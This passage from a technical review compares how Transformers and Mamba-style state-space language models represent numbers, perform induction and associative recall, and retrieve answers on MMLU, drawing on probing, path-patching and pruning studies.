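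Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that no linear probe can beat chance when $\Phi_T = 0$. This holds only for probes that rely on the averages, which are equal in that case. For example, if four even numbers had the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers all had 0, both averages would be 0, but a threshold at 0.5 would classify seven of the eight correctly. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this half of the theorem.

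### What the controlled runs found

The pretrained models differ in their data, tokenizers and size, so Fu and colleagues trained their own models, with about 300 million parameters each, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. These were a Transformer, Gated DeltaNet, an LSTM and one SSM, Mamba-2. Mamba-1, Falcon-Mamba and xLSTM appear only as pretrained models.

They report probe accuracy as Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. For $T = 10$, a $\kappa$ of 85 corresponds to about 87 per cent accuracy. The table gives $\kappa$ for the last digit under two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training.

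| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

The Transformer has the best score overall, but Mamba-2 beats it when both are trained with AdamW. Changing the optimizer changes the Transformer's score by 13 points, more than the 9-point gap between the two models under Muon. These scores are therefore not evidence that attention is better or worse than an SSM at organising numbers by their last digit.

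The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's, but its ratio of separation to scatter along the best direction was about a hundred times smaller. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections raised its $\kappa$ from chance to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd from even. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have residual connections, so some of the apparent agreement between attention and SSMs may come from these connections.

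The pretrained SSMs do just as well. For the last digit, $\kappa$ is 99.9 in Mamba-2.8B and 100 in both Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llama-3-8B. But both architectures have an embedding table, so one would expect them to be alike there. Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers on numbers of up to six digits, which the tokenizers split into several tokens, and again found near-perfect scores for the last digit. Identifying the last digit still requires no memory, because the final token always contains it. The probes stayed at chance in both architectures on the remainder after division by 7, which depends on every digit.

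### Which parts of the text matter

To find out what in the text produces readable digits, Fu and colleagues removed particular kinds of information from it, always leaving the ordinary words in place, and then retrained the Transformer with Muon.

| Change | What remains | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | most links between numbers | 77.2 |
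| Windows of 64 tokens | nearby context | 72.0 |
| Each number isolated from all others | links between numbers and words | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | one preceding token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | sequences of numbers, without their own context | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | frequency alone | chance |

The spikes survived every change, including the last. In a plain-language account of the work, Fu and colleagues write that the spikes arise easily, while the geometry is harder to obtain. How well digits can be read depends on several sources of information in the text, and no single source accounts for the full score.

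In the run with windows of two tokens, the Transformer still reached nearly half its usual score. With only one earlier token available, an SSM's state would have almost nothing to compress, and how a network carries information forward can hardly matter. A good part of this geometry therefore seems to need no long-range mechanism in either architecture. Fu and colleagues ran these tests only on the Transformer, so whether Mamba-2 relies on the same information in the text is still open.

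### From readable structure to structure in use

Other work on numbers makes stronger claims of universality, though only for Transformers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and called their number representations almost perfectly universal. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in every pair of models, but this is weaker evidence than the paper's probe results, because raw counts already have spikes. The probes recovered the exact value of numbers they had not been trained on, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases.

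In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) changed a model's embeddings to test whether it uses the information a probe can read from them. Their probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999 in Llama 3 1B. When they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave-like pattern of the others, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. The experiment is small, but it is causal evidence that the pattern matters for arithmetic.

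Kadlčík and colleagues also found an exception in OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings have little of the wave-like pattern even though the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. The absence of such a pattern therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. If Mamba lacked a pattern that Transformers have, it might still represent the same information in another form.

### Training on modular addition

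Similarity can also come from the task. When Fu and colleagues used two optimizers to train Transformers from scratch only on addition, the result depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. Nine-digit numbers occupy three tokens, and each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, so 700 plus 600 leaves 300 and carries 1. In this setting, probes for the last digit were near-perfect with both optimizers. With three-digit numbers and sums below 1000, no sum wraps around, and the embeddings varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

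Modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, is a standard test case because researchers have worked out how a one-layer Transformer does it. *A short project on Mamba*, which reports about 20 hours of informal work, tried a version of the task on a heavily simplified Mamba. The network took two numbers as input and had to determine whether their sum was divisible by 113. It first fitted its training examples and only later began to generalise, a pattern called grokking. As it generalised, its gate activations became more synchronised across examples, and they differed somewhat between odd and even sums.

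This shows that grokking also happens outside Transformers, but not which algorithm the network learned. The project did not test whether the network represents numbers as waves, or remove components to see whether the answers changed. The yes-or-no format also makes the task a weak test of addition, because a network that always answers "no" is right 99.1 per cent of the time if all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 are equally common. Because the network kept only one simplified state update, even a complete account of it might not apply to a real Mamba layer.

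Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, carried out the missing tests on an older kind of recurrent network. It had to produce the full answer, $a + b$ modulo 113. The algorithm known from the Transformer represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$ and combines them with the identity

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b) = \cos \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b - \sin \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

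The network can then score each candidate answer $c$ by the sum of $\cos \omega_k(a+b-c)$ over its frequencies. This sum is highest when $c$ is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high, so using several frequencies makes the choice more reliable.

The recurrent network used six frequencies, and the same six appeared in its embeddings, its hidden states and its output weights. Its final state matched the predicted waves in $a + b$ with errors below 2 per cent. Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing three together lowered it to 87.3 per cent, four to 28.3, and all six to 0.885, which is chance. These ablations are much stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than matching spikes would be. The same experiment on a standard Mamba layer would need little compute, but the layer would have to remember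 only two numbers, so the experiment would not test the limits of its fixed-size state.

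## Induction and where each architecture stores an association

Associative recall requires much more memory than adding two numbers, because the model must keep every key-value pair it reads until the query identifies the one it needs. In ordinary text, the same skill appears as induction. A model that has read an unusual name once can complete it when the first half appears again. Researchers have traced induction by causal intervention in both Transformers and Mamba, which allows a direct comparison of their algorithms.

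### One lookup in a Transformer

In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", the letters are keys and the digits are their values, so the correct continuation is 3.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | C |

Matching the second C to the first does not help a Transformer predict the token 3. The first C is at position 3, which holds information only about C and the tokens before it. The token 3 is at position 4, and a position cannot attend to later ones.

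The standard solution uses two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position. Position 4 then represents "3, preceded by C", so the association between C and 3 is stored at the position of the value. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the C at position 7 and compares it with keys that encode what preceded each position. Position 4 matches, the head copies the 3 from there, and the model predicts 3.

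In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer Transformer on synthetic data and found this division of labour in its attention maps. The first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and the second-layer head attends mainly to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current one. Barez and colleagues report that ablations confirm that small attention-only models depend on induction heads for in-context learning. These heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. The mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs, so the two-head circuit does not fully describe a model like Llama.

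*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) gives the theoretical reason for the second layer, but the limit is more about efficiency than possibility. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, points out that a single layer can gather almost the whole context into one position and leave the matching to the MLP. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer one succeeded with 16.

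The first step also depends on position information, because the head has to pick out the previous token. When Arora and colleagues removed the position embeddings from their Transformer, its accuracy on associative recall fell from 100 to 5.6 per cent.

### The same lookup in a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer has a shortcut. At position 5, the short convolution computes

$$x_5 = \text{SiLU}(w_0 \odot u_5 + w_1 \odot u_4 + w_2 \odot u_3 + w_3 \odot u_2)$$

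where $u_5$ comes from F, $u_4$ from 3 and $u_3$ from C. Every channel has its own four weights. One group of channels can therefore carry the token two places back, another group the token one place back, and others the current token.

That is enough for a complete lookup. (The tokens A and C in the example are unrelated to the layer's $A_t$ and $C_t$.) Suppose the layer computes the write vector $\hat{B}_5$ from channels that carry the token two places back, which is C, while other channels carry 3 into the SSM. The update multiplies the write vector by the input carrying 3, which stores 3 under a label for C. At position 7, the layer computes the read-out vector $C_7$ from channels that carry the current token, which is again C. If the layer has learned to give a token similar write and read-out vectors, the read-out returns 3.

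A single layer has joined the key and value, stored the pair at the position of F, which belongs to neither, and then retrieved it. The equations allow other wirings, but trained models do something close to this one.

### Tracing the pair through Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the induction circuit in pretrained Mamba-130M. Their prompts had the form "A B … A", with random tokens and the two As between 8 and 128 positions apart. In the corrupted prompts, a different token replaced B. For each condition, they measured how far the logit of B fell, averaged over 128 prompts.

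They first replaced the state of one layer at a time, just before the second A, with the state from the corrupted prompt. Layer 17, of 24 layers numbered from 0, had by far the largest effect. Patching it lowered the logit by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. A drop of 8 divides the odds of B against any token whose logit is unchanged by about 3,000. Layer 20 had the second-largest effect, with drops of 0.7 to 2.0. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but patching layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, so the full circuit probably has minor parts that they did not investigate.

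Next they patched the convolved input to layer 17's SSM, one position at a time. Patching the position directly after B produced nearly the whole effect, lowering the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Patching the position of B itself changed the logit by no more than 0.01.

Both A and B reach the state through layer 17's convolution. At the position after B, the convolution takes its input from that position and the three before it, which include those of A and B. Patching B's contribution lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2. With prompts that changed the first A instead, patching A's contribution lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4.

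As a control, Wang and colleagues also patched the convolution's input at B's position in the prompts with a changed A. If an earlier layer had copied A to B's position, as a previous-token head does in a Transformer, the patch should have had a large effect, but it moved the logit by at most 1.5. So Mamba-130M seems not to rely on an earlier layer to join A and B.

Wang and colleagues named this delay the off-by-one motif. Their patches show in detail how the pair enters the state. They show less about how it is read out, because none of them targets the read-out vector at the second A.

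Mohan and colleagues studied induction in Mamba without intervening, by comparing recurrent states at matching positions of repeated sequences. They found high cosine similarity and concluded that Mamba needs longer contexts than a Transformer before induction emerges. This is much weaker evidence than patching, because two states will be similar whenever the layer has just processed the same few tokens, whether or not it looks anything up. In the patching experiments, layer 17 had about as large an effect when the As were 8 tokens apart as when they were 128 apart.

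### Names that arrive one position late

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already observed the delay in a larger model, the 48-layer Mamba-370M. They used prompts that introduce three people and then name two of them again. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends before naming the person to whom Lauren and Isaac give a necklace. The right answer is Lucas, the only name that occurs once. The model gets about 96 per cent of such prompts right.

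To find the layers that have to move information between positions, researchers fed every layer's convolution with activations from a corrupted prompt. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always chosen first. Every resulting set included layers 39 and 15, but only 18 per cent included layer 0. Removing layer 0 entirely does hurt performance, but it seems to process each token in place rather than move information between positions.

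Inside layer 39, each name affects the state one position late. Layer 39's own convolution causes this shift, rather than an earlier layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's weights one at a time and found that the effect came from the weight on the preceding token, at the position after the name.

They then used the shift to change the model's answers. They averaged the SSM's input at the position after each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This switched the output to the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. The result is strong causal evidence that the names enter the state at that position, and that the layer represents them as directions that can be added and subtracted.

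Averages taken from the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with averages from the second sentence, where names are repeated. Layer 39 is a bottleneck in this circuit, but its convolution cannot reach back far enough to detect a repetition, so some earlier layer must already have marked the repeated names.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Mamba-130M. They patched the convolved input at every layer and position, and the answer changed only when they patched the position directly after a name. Two groups have now found the same delay in two pretrained models of different sizes.

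### Where small models keep the key

Arora and colleagues studied how different architectures learn recall by training two-layer models on that task alone. They used about 100,000 sequences, each containing 32 key-value pairs followed by one query, with 8,192 possible keys and values in total.

Besides a Transformer (labelled "Attention") and Mamba, they tested Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention; DeltaNet, whose recurrence corrects what it has already stored under a key; Hyena, which relies on long convolutions; and H3, an SSM older than Mamba.

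Their test corrupts the key, so that the model does little better than guessing among the 32 values. It then restores the original activation at one position, here between the first and second layers. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models of width 256.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
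| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the Transformer and Based, the first layer attaches the key to the value, and the second layer still has to look up the value. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the first layer already moves the relevant information to the query's position. H3 barely learns the task, so its results don't show which mechanism it uses.

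Arora and colleagues first classed Mamba's solution as direct retrieval, in which the model forms the association only when the query arrives. Results from one-layer models supported this. At width 256, Mamba reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with one layer and 91.3 per cent with two, while a one-layer Transformer failed.

### From direct retrieval to induction

The test examined only activations between layers, so it could not distinguish a layer that makes the association at the last moment from one that makes it early and looks it up later. A one-layer model that succeeds could be doing either.

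To test whether Mamba's associative recall depends on its short convolution, Arora and colleagues retrained the model with convolutions of three, two and one positions, and with none. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two positions, but failed almost completely without a convolution or with a width of one, which mixes no information between positions. A short convolution is not sufficient, however, since Hyena also has one and still does badly.

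They then restored the key inside the layer, at the output of the convolution. Ten of their trained Mamba models performed well enough to test. In nine of them, restoring the output at the position of the next key (F in the running example) brought the answer back. The tenth model moved the key to the position of its value, in the second layer.

Arora and colleagues call it unusual for a model to move the key and the value to the following key, but they reclassified Mamba as performing induction because it associates first and retrieves later. The following key is exactly where the off-by-one motif places the association, although these small models had never processed English text. The two studies complement each other because this experiment tracks only the key, while the patches in Mamba-130M track both the key and the value.

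They opened up only Mamba's layers in this way. DeltaNet and Hyena may have a similar step that the test between layers cannot detect.

### When keys and values are not neighbours

A convolution can join a key to its value only if the two are close together, and in real text they often aren't. In Arora and colleagues' example, "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect John with chicken across a verb, and other phrasings would put more words between them.

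They therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree, and the model must identify the parent of a queried symbol. The number of tokens between parent and child varies, so the model can no longer rely on "the token before". Mamba matched or beat every other architecture. With its convolution in place, it again showed the pattern of direct retrieval.

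Mamba still learned the task without the convolution. At width 256 it reached 93.4 per cent, compared with 92.2 for Based with its convolutions. When the researchers intervened between layers and restored the value's position, most of the performance now returned, as it had for the Transformer. An SSM can therefore learn two-layer induction, in which the first layer's recurrence attaches the key to the value and the second layer looks it up.

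A weakness of the task is that some parent-child pairs are more common than others, so a model can score well above zero by memorising the grammar. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs out of training, a Transformer had 95.6 per cent accuracy on the training pairs but 68.1 per cent on the held-out ones. The interventions gave largely the same results for both kinds of pair, so the mechanism is unlikely to be only a product of memorisation.

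It is still unclear why Mamba without a convolution learns this solution for trees and not for plain associative recall, where joining neighbours looks easier. The tasks also differ in vocabulary size (20 symbols against 8,192), and nobody has separated the effect of vocabulary size from that of task structure.

### Convolution or recurrence

Unlike a standard Transformer, Mamba has a fixed-size state and a short convolution. Results on the tree task suggest that the convolution determines where the association forms. The reverse experiment is to add a short convolution to a Transformer and see whether its circuit changes.

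Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, made about the smallest change possible. Each attention head mixes the key at every position with the key one position earlier, and does the same for the values:

$$\hat{k}_s = \alpha_1 k_s + \alpha_2 k_{s-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_s = \beta_1 v_s + \beta_2 v_{s-1}$$

This adds four learned numbers per head. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, position 4 of the example has the key of C and the value of 3, so a head at position 7 can search for C and get 3 in one step.

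One such layer learned induction perfectly when trained on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000. One standard layer with the same number of parameters could hardly learn it, and two standard layers learned it much more slowly. The change did not help with memorising fixed three-token sequences, so the benefit seems specific to looking things up in the context. Xu and colleagues also pretrained language models with up to 19 billion parameters this way and report better performance or faster convergence.

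Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, prove that a single attention layer solves associative recall if a convolution delays its keys by one position. In their experiments, one such layer trained on 128-token sequences kept its accuracy on longer ones, but two Mamba layers did not, which they attribute to Mamba's finite state. In Allen-Zhu's copying test, one Transformer layer with a short convolution also needed a width of only 16, the same as two ordinary layers.

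In both architectures, the number of layers used for induction thus depends on whether the model has a convolution. A Transformer with a convolution can do induction in a single layer, and Mamba without one can learn to use two. The evidence for the Transformer result comes partly from proofs and training results, since these studies of modified Transformers did not repeat Arora and colleagues' interventions.

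Short convolutions also account for some of the apparent benefit of a better recurrence. Allen-Zhu inserted them, as "Canon layers", at several points in each layer and found that in synthetic tasks, Mamba-2 without its built-in convolution fell to the level of gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) extended the comparison to 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens. All the recurrent models kept their built-in convolution, and half of them also received Canon layers.

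At 1.3 billion parameters, gated linear attention averaged 56.9 on 13 standard benchmarks without Canon layers, and Gated DeltaNet averaged 58.0. With them, the scores were 59.7 and 59.4. Mamba-2 stayed at 58.1. Allen-Zhu infers that the more elaborate recurrences had mostly been mixing neighbouring tokens. Benchmark averages cannot establish this on their own, but they do show that comparing two recurrences is risky unless both have the same local mixing. (The Mamba-2 in this study also had MLPs and half its usual depth.)

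Canon layers also helped Transformers. At 8 billion parameters, a Llama model with Canon layers matched the plain model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving, after training on about 30 per cent fewer tokens. Using a full attention layer to fetch the previous token therefore appears to be inefficient.

Even with the convolution, the recurrent models were less reliable than the Transformers. Allen-Zhu asked each model for a birth year stated earlier in the text. With 500 unrelated tokens in between, the Transformers were at least 99.5 per cent accurate and the recurrent models between 72 and 98 per cent. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model exceeded 73 per cent. The convolution largely determines where a model joins a pair, but how well the model can find that pair later depends on whether it has attention or a fixed-size state.

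The distinction between the architectures may also be fading. Allen-Zhu notes that two very large open Transformers, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin 535B-A23B, now apply short convolutions to their keys, and Inkling also applies them to its values. If these models use the convolutions for induction, the textbook two-layer circuit may no longer describe them. Mamba-3 has moved the other way by dropping the short convolution. It blends neighbouring tokens but writes each token's content only under that token's own label. Judging by the algebra alone, a single Mamba-3 layer could not join C to 3, so the model would presumably need two.

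### Whether it is the same algorithm

Wang and colleagues concluded that the two architectures share an induction algorithm. Arora and colleagues' first results seemed to contradict this, but with the later experiments included, the two groups disagree about very little besides terminology.

| Model | Where key and value meet | What joins them | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | at the value | attention in an earlier layer | two |
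| Transformer with shifted keys | at the value | one-step shift | one |
| Mamba | one position after the value | short convolution | one |
| Mamba without convolution, tree task | at the value | recurrence in the first layer | two |

Mamba and Transformers run the same induction algorithm if induction means storing an association while reading the text and looking it up later, but not if it must also involve two layers, with the association stored at the value. This narrower definition also excludes a Transformer with shifted keys, which differs from a standard one by four numbers per head, so it describes one circuit and is of little use for distinguishing attention from recurrence.

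The broader definition also has a drawback, because it covers models that differ greatly in how many pairs they can handle. After the join, a Transformer keeps each association in a separate cache entry, while Mamba adds them all to one state, where they can interfere. Both models then look up the answer, so it is fair to describe their steps as the same algorithm, but only the Transformer can choose among the original entries.

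The evidence also covers only part of what large models do. The small models had two layers and performed one task, and the patching in Mamba-130M used random tokens. The gather and aggregate heads that Bick and colleagues describe suggest that large SSMs also spread retrieval over two layers when they answer questions, as Mamba does on trees when its convolution is removed.

### Why one position late

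Nobody has explained the off-by-one motif. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they do not yet know why the shift occurs, and Wang and colleagues call its cause and purpose unclear.

There is a related debate about why recurrent models need short convolutions. In a conjecture on the blog kexue.fm, Jianlin Su of Moonshot AI treats the state as a small model that learns while it reads, with each key-value pair as a training example. The chief technology officer of Liquid AI, which builds models with short convolutions, describes the same view (mlechner, in *Flipping the Script*). On this account, mixing neighbouring tokens would help because if a key and its value come from the same token, the state can learn only to map tokens to themselves. This would explain the need for a convolution but not for a delay, since the key of C and the value 3 are both available at position 4.

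The experiments do rule some explanations out, or at least make them unlikely.

- The architecture does not force the delay. With a convolution of two positions, the layer at F can reach 3 but not C, so it cannot join the pair there. Arora and colleagues' Mamba models learned associative recall with such a convolution anyway, presumably by joining the pair at the value.
- English text is not the cause, because the delay also appears in models trained only on random pairs.
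- The need to collect a key and a value in one place cannot be the whole story. In the indirect-object task the names arrive late even though the next token is often just a comma or "and".
- The layer does not seem to be waiting for a name to end. For names of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the write directly after the first token.

It may matter that the delay has almost no effect on recall. In "C 3", C can return no earlier than the position right after the 3. A Mamba layer updates its state before reading from it, so a pair written at that position can be read there. Only a repeated token such as "C C" would need the pair sooner. Training therefore does little to favor writing without delay, and a small advantage in how easily the model learns one set of convolution weights could determine whether it writes with the delay.

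This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could train small Mamba models with convolutions of two, three and four positions, using several random seeds for each, and restore the key inside the layer as Arora and colleagues did. If the delay is an accident of learning, the three- and four-position models should sometimes join the pair at the value. If they never do, writing late must have some advantage that the recall task alone does not reveal. Mamba-370M is close to the three-position case because the convolution weight for the oldest of its four positions is always zero, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect is due to a bug in the training code.

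## Retrieval in large pretrained models

Questions put to large models seldom repeat a token as neatly as induction tests do, and the information needed to answer them often spans several words. Bick and colleagues studied such cases by analyzing the internals of Llama-3.1-8B (a Transformer), Falcon-Mamba-7B (a Mamba-1 model), and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama). They mainly used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

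### From an option to its letter

One MMLU question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and lists four options on separate lines: A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP, D. Access Port. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model must reply with a letter, so it has to both know that the answer is an access point and find the letter that labels that option. Benchmarks such as PIQA and HellaSwag don't require this lookup, because they compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer.

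Llama finds the letter with two attention heads. At the line break after each option, the gather head (head 22 in layer 16, counting from 0) attends to that option's tokens and stores a summary of its letter and text. In layer 17, the aggregate head (head 24) attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks. It gives the most weight to the one after "Access Point" and copies that summary to the end of the prompt, and the model answers B.

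The order of the text explains part of this arrangement. The letter B comes before its option, and neither architecture can send information backwards, so the letter's position can't hold the option's text. The end of the option is the first position where both the letter and the full text are available. The two architectures might therefore combine them in the same place just because of how the question is laid out.

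### Cutting Llama down to two heads

Bick and colleagues first deleted layers one at a time from the end of Llama, which can still produce an answer from the residual stream of an earlier layer. Scores on six knowledge tests fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy hardly changed until the deletions reached layer 17, when it dropped sharply.

The smallest network that still did well consists of layers 0 to 17 and has about 4 billion parameters. Removing either of its last two layers cut MMLU accuracy but barely affected the knowledge tests. The researchers then switched off every head in those two layers except the gather head and the aggregate head. With both heads, the model scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. It scored 24.4 per cent without the gather head and 25.6 per cent without the aggregate head, about the same as random guessing. The average on the knowledge tests stayed at 39 per cent throughout.

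The full Llama averages 68.5 per cent on those knowledge tests. The pruned model scores far lower on them but almost matches the full model on MMLU, so Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU mainly measures retrieval. This goes a little too far, because the pruned model still needs knowledge to identify the right option. The knowledge tests also require accurate probabilities for whole phrases, which the deleted layers may help to produce.

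Pruning also makes Llama look more fragile than it is. Switching off the ten most important retrieval heads in the full model lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.1 to 61.9 per cent, so the model has some spare retrieval heads. But switching off the top twenty, only 2 per cent of its 1,024 heads, lowered accuracy to 38.1 per cent, while the knowledge average was still 64.8.

The two heads also matter outside multiple-choice questions. In a key-value test, the full Llama read a list of pairs such as "scallops:84" and "present:50" and had to give the number for one word. With 20 pairs, it was right 85.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent without the gather head and to 62 per cent without the aggregate head. Removing the aggregate head reduced accuracy more on longer lists.

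How much a single head matters depends on the prompt. When the prompt ended in "is" with no space after it, single heads had clear effects with lists of 20 to 30 pairs. Adding the space, which makes the prompt more natural, spread retrieval over more heads, and single heads had similar effects only with much longer lists.

The published ranking of Llama-3.1-8B's 50 most important heads for this test may belong to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. It includes neither of the two heads, although a head whose removal leaves 62 per cent accuracy should rank about sixth. All the head numbers in the ranking are also below 24, the number of heads per layer in Llama-3.2-3B.

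### The same steps in two SSMs

Each Mamba-2 head and each Mamba-1 channel has its own weight matrix, so Bick and colleagues could repeat the pruning on these units. In Llamba, the critical layers were 16 and 17 of 32, where they kept one gather head and two aggregate heads. In Falcon-Mamba, the critical layers were 35 and 36 of 64, where they kept four gather channels and four aggregate channels. The table gives the pruned models' MMLU accuracy in per cent.

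| Units kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3 | 58.9 | 52.3 |
| Aggregate only | 24.4 | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| Gather only | 25.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 29.8 | 25.0 |

This shows that the selected units matter, but not that they gather and aggregate. To test that, the researchers masked the units' weight matrices. A gather head could move information only within one option and into its last token, and an aggregate head could read only from those last tokens. All three models were as accurate with the masks as without them. (The comparison must be with the pruned models, since pruned Falcon-Mamba recovers only part of the full model's score.)

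The masking test is the best evidence for a shared mechanism because it could easily have failed. If Falcon-Mamba had retrieved the letter directly from the words of each option, the mask on the aggregate channels would have blocked the retrieval. The test shows that the two steps are sufficient, but the unmasked models may also use other mechanisms.

### Blurred patterns and weaker heads

The weight maps of the two SSMs are smoother than Llama's. Their gather heads include tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads put weight on the tokens next to line breaks as well as on the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the hidden state, which changes gradually and so blurs the boundaries between segments.

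The two steps also depend on each other less in the SSMs than in Llama. Removing either one reduces Llama to chance, whereas the SSMs keep roughly 40 to 50 per cent of their margin over guessing. Bick and colleagues describe all three models as falling to near-random levels, which is inaccurate for the SSMs. The SSMs may keep part of their margin because of the blurring, since an aggregate head that also reads the tokens next to a line break could pick up part of an option without the gather step.

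SSMs also seem to need more aggregate heads. Pruned Llama recovers 98 per cent of the full model's MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba recovers 95 per cent with two and Falcon-Mamba recovers 86 per cent with four channels. But Falcon-Mamba uses Mamba-1, whose channels each output one number per position, while a Llama head outputs 128, so four channels are a very small part of the model. The comparison with Llamba is fairer because its heads are as wide as Llama's.

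Removing heads from the full models gives similar results. With 30 retrieval heads removed, Llamba-8B's MMLU score fell from 60.7 to 58.1 per cent, while Llama-8B's fell from 68.1 to 38.7. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads. The smaller Llamba-3B fits this explanation less well, since it lost 10 points when the first ten heads were removed and little after that.

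### Gates that react too late

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found an explanation for weak retrieval besides the obvious one, the state's fixed size. Two pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, read a phone book after being told whose number to find. Their accuracy fell as the phone book grew, even though they needed to remember only one number and the size of the state should hardly have mattered.

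Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. Accuracy rose almost as much when the delta gates at the phone number's tokens, about ten of them, were copied from a run with this flag into a run without it. Copying the gates in the other direction removed the benefit. Multiplying the gates at those tokens by a constant made the model nearly perfect.

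The state can hold the number, but the model fails to write it strongly enough. Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to how late in the network the target entry becomes distinguishable from the others. With the flag, a linear probe could pick out the target after one or two layers. Without the flag, the probe could do this reliably only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already updated their states.

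### What Llamba inherited from Llama

Llamba's two steps are in the same layers as Llama's, but this is weak evidence that the architectures converge, because the training method is designed to produce this kind of match. The method, MOHAWK, comes from *Transformers to SSMs* (2024). It keeps the layout of an existing Transformer and replaces only the attention.

In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) distilled Llama into a Mamba-2 model in three steps. They first trained the weight matrix of each Mamba-2 layer to match Llama's attention matrix in the same layer. Next they trained each layer to reproduce the output of Llama's layer. Finally they copied Llama's MLPs, embeddings and output weights, and trained the whole model to match Llama's predictions. Llamba-8B needed only 12 billion training tokens. They also removed the nonlinear function after the short convolution and started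 training with the convolution switched off. These changes make Llamba more like a Transformer than an ordinary Mamba-2 model is.

Llamba's gathering in layer 16 and aggregating in layer 17 are therefore best seen as inherited from Llama, its Transformer teacher. Llamba scores 61.0 per cent on MMLU against Llama's 68.0, which shows that Mamba-2 layers can carry out the two steps fairly well. But this result doesn't show what an SSM would learn without a Transformer teacher.

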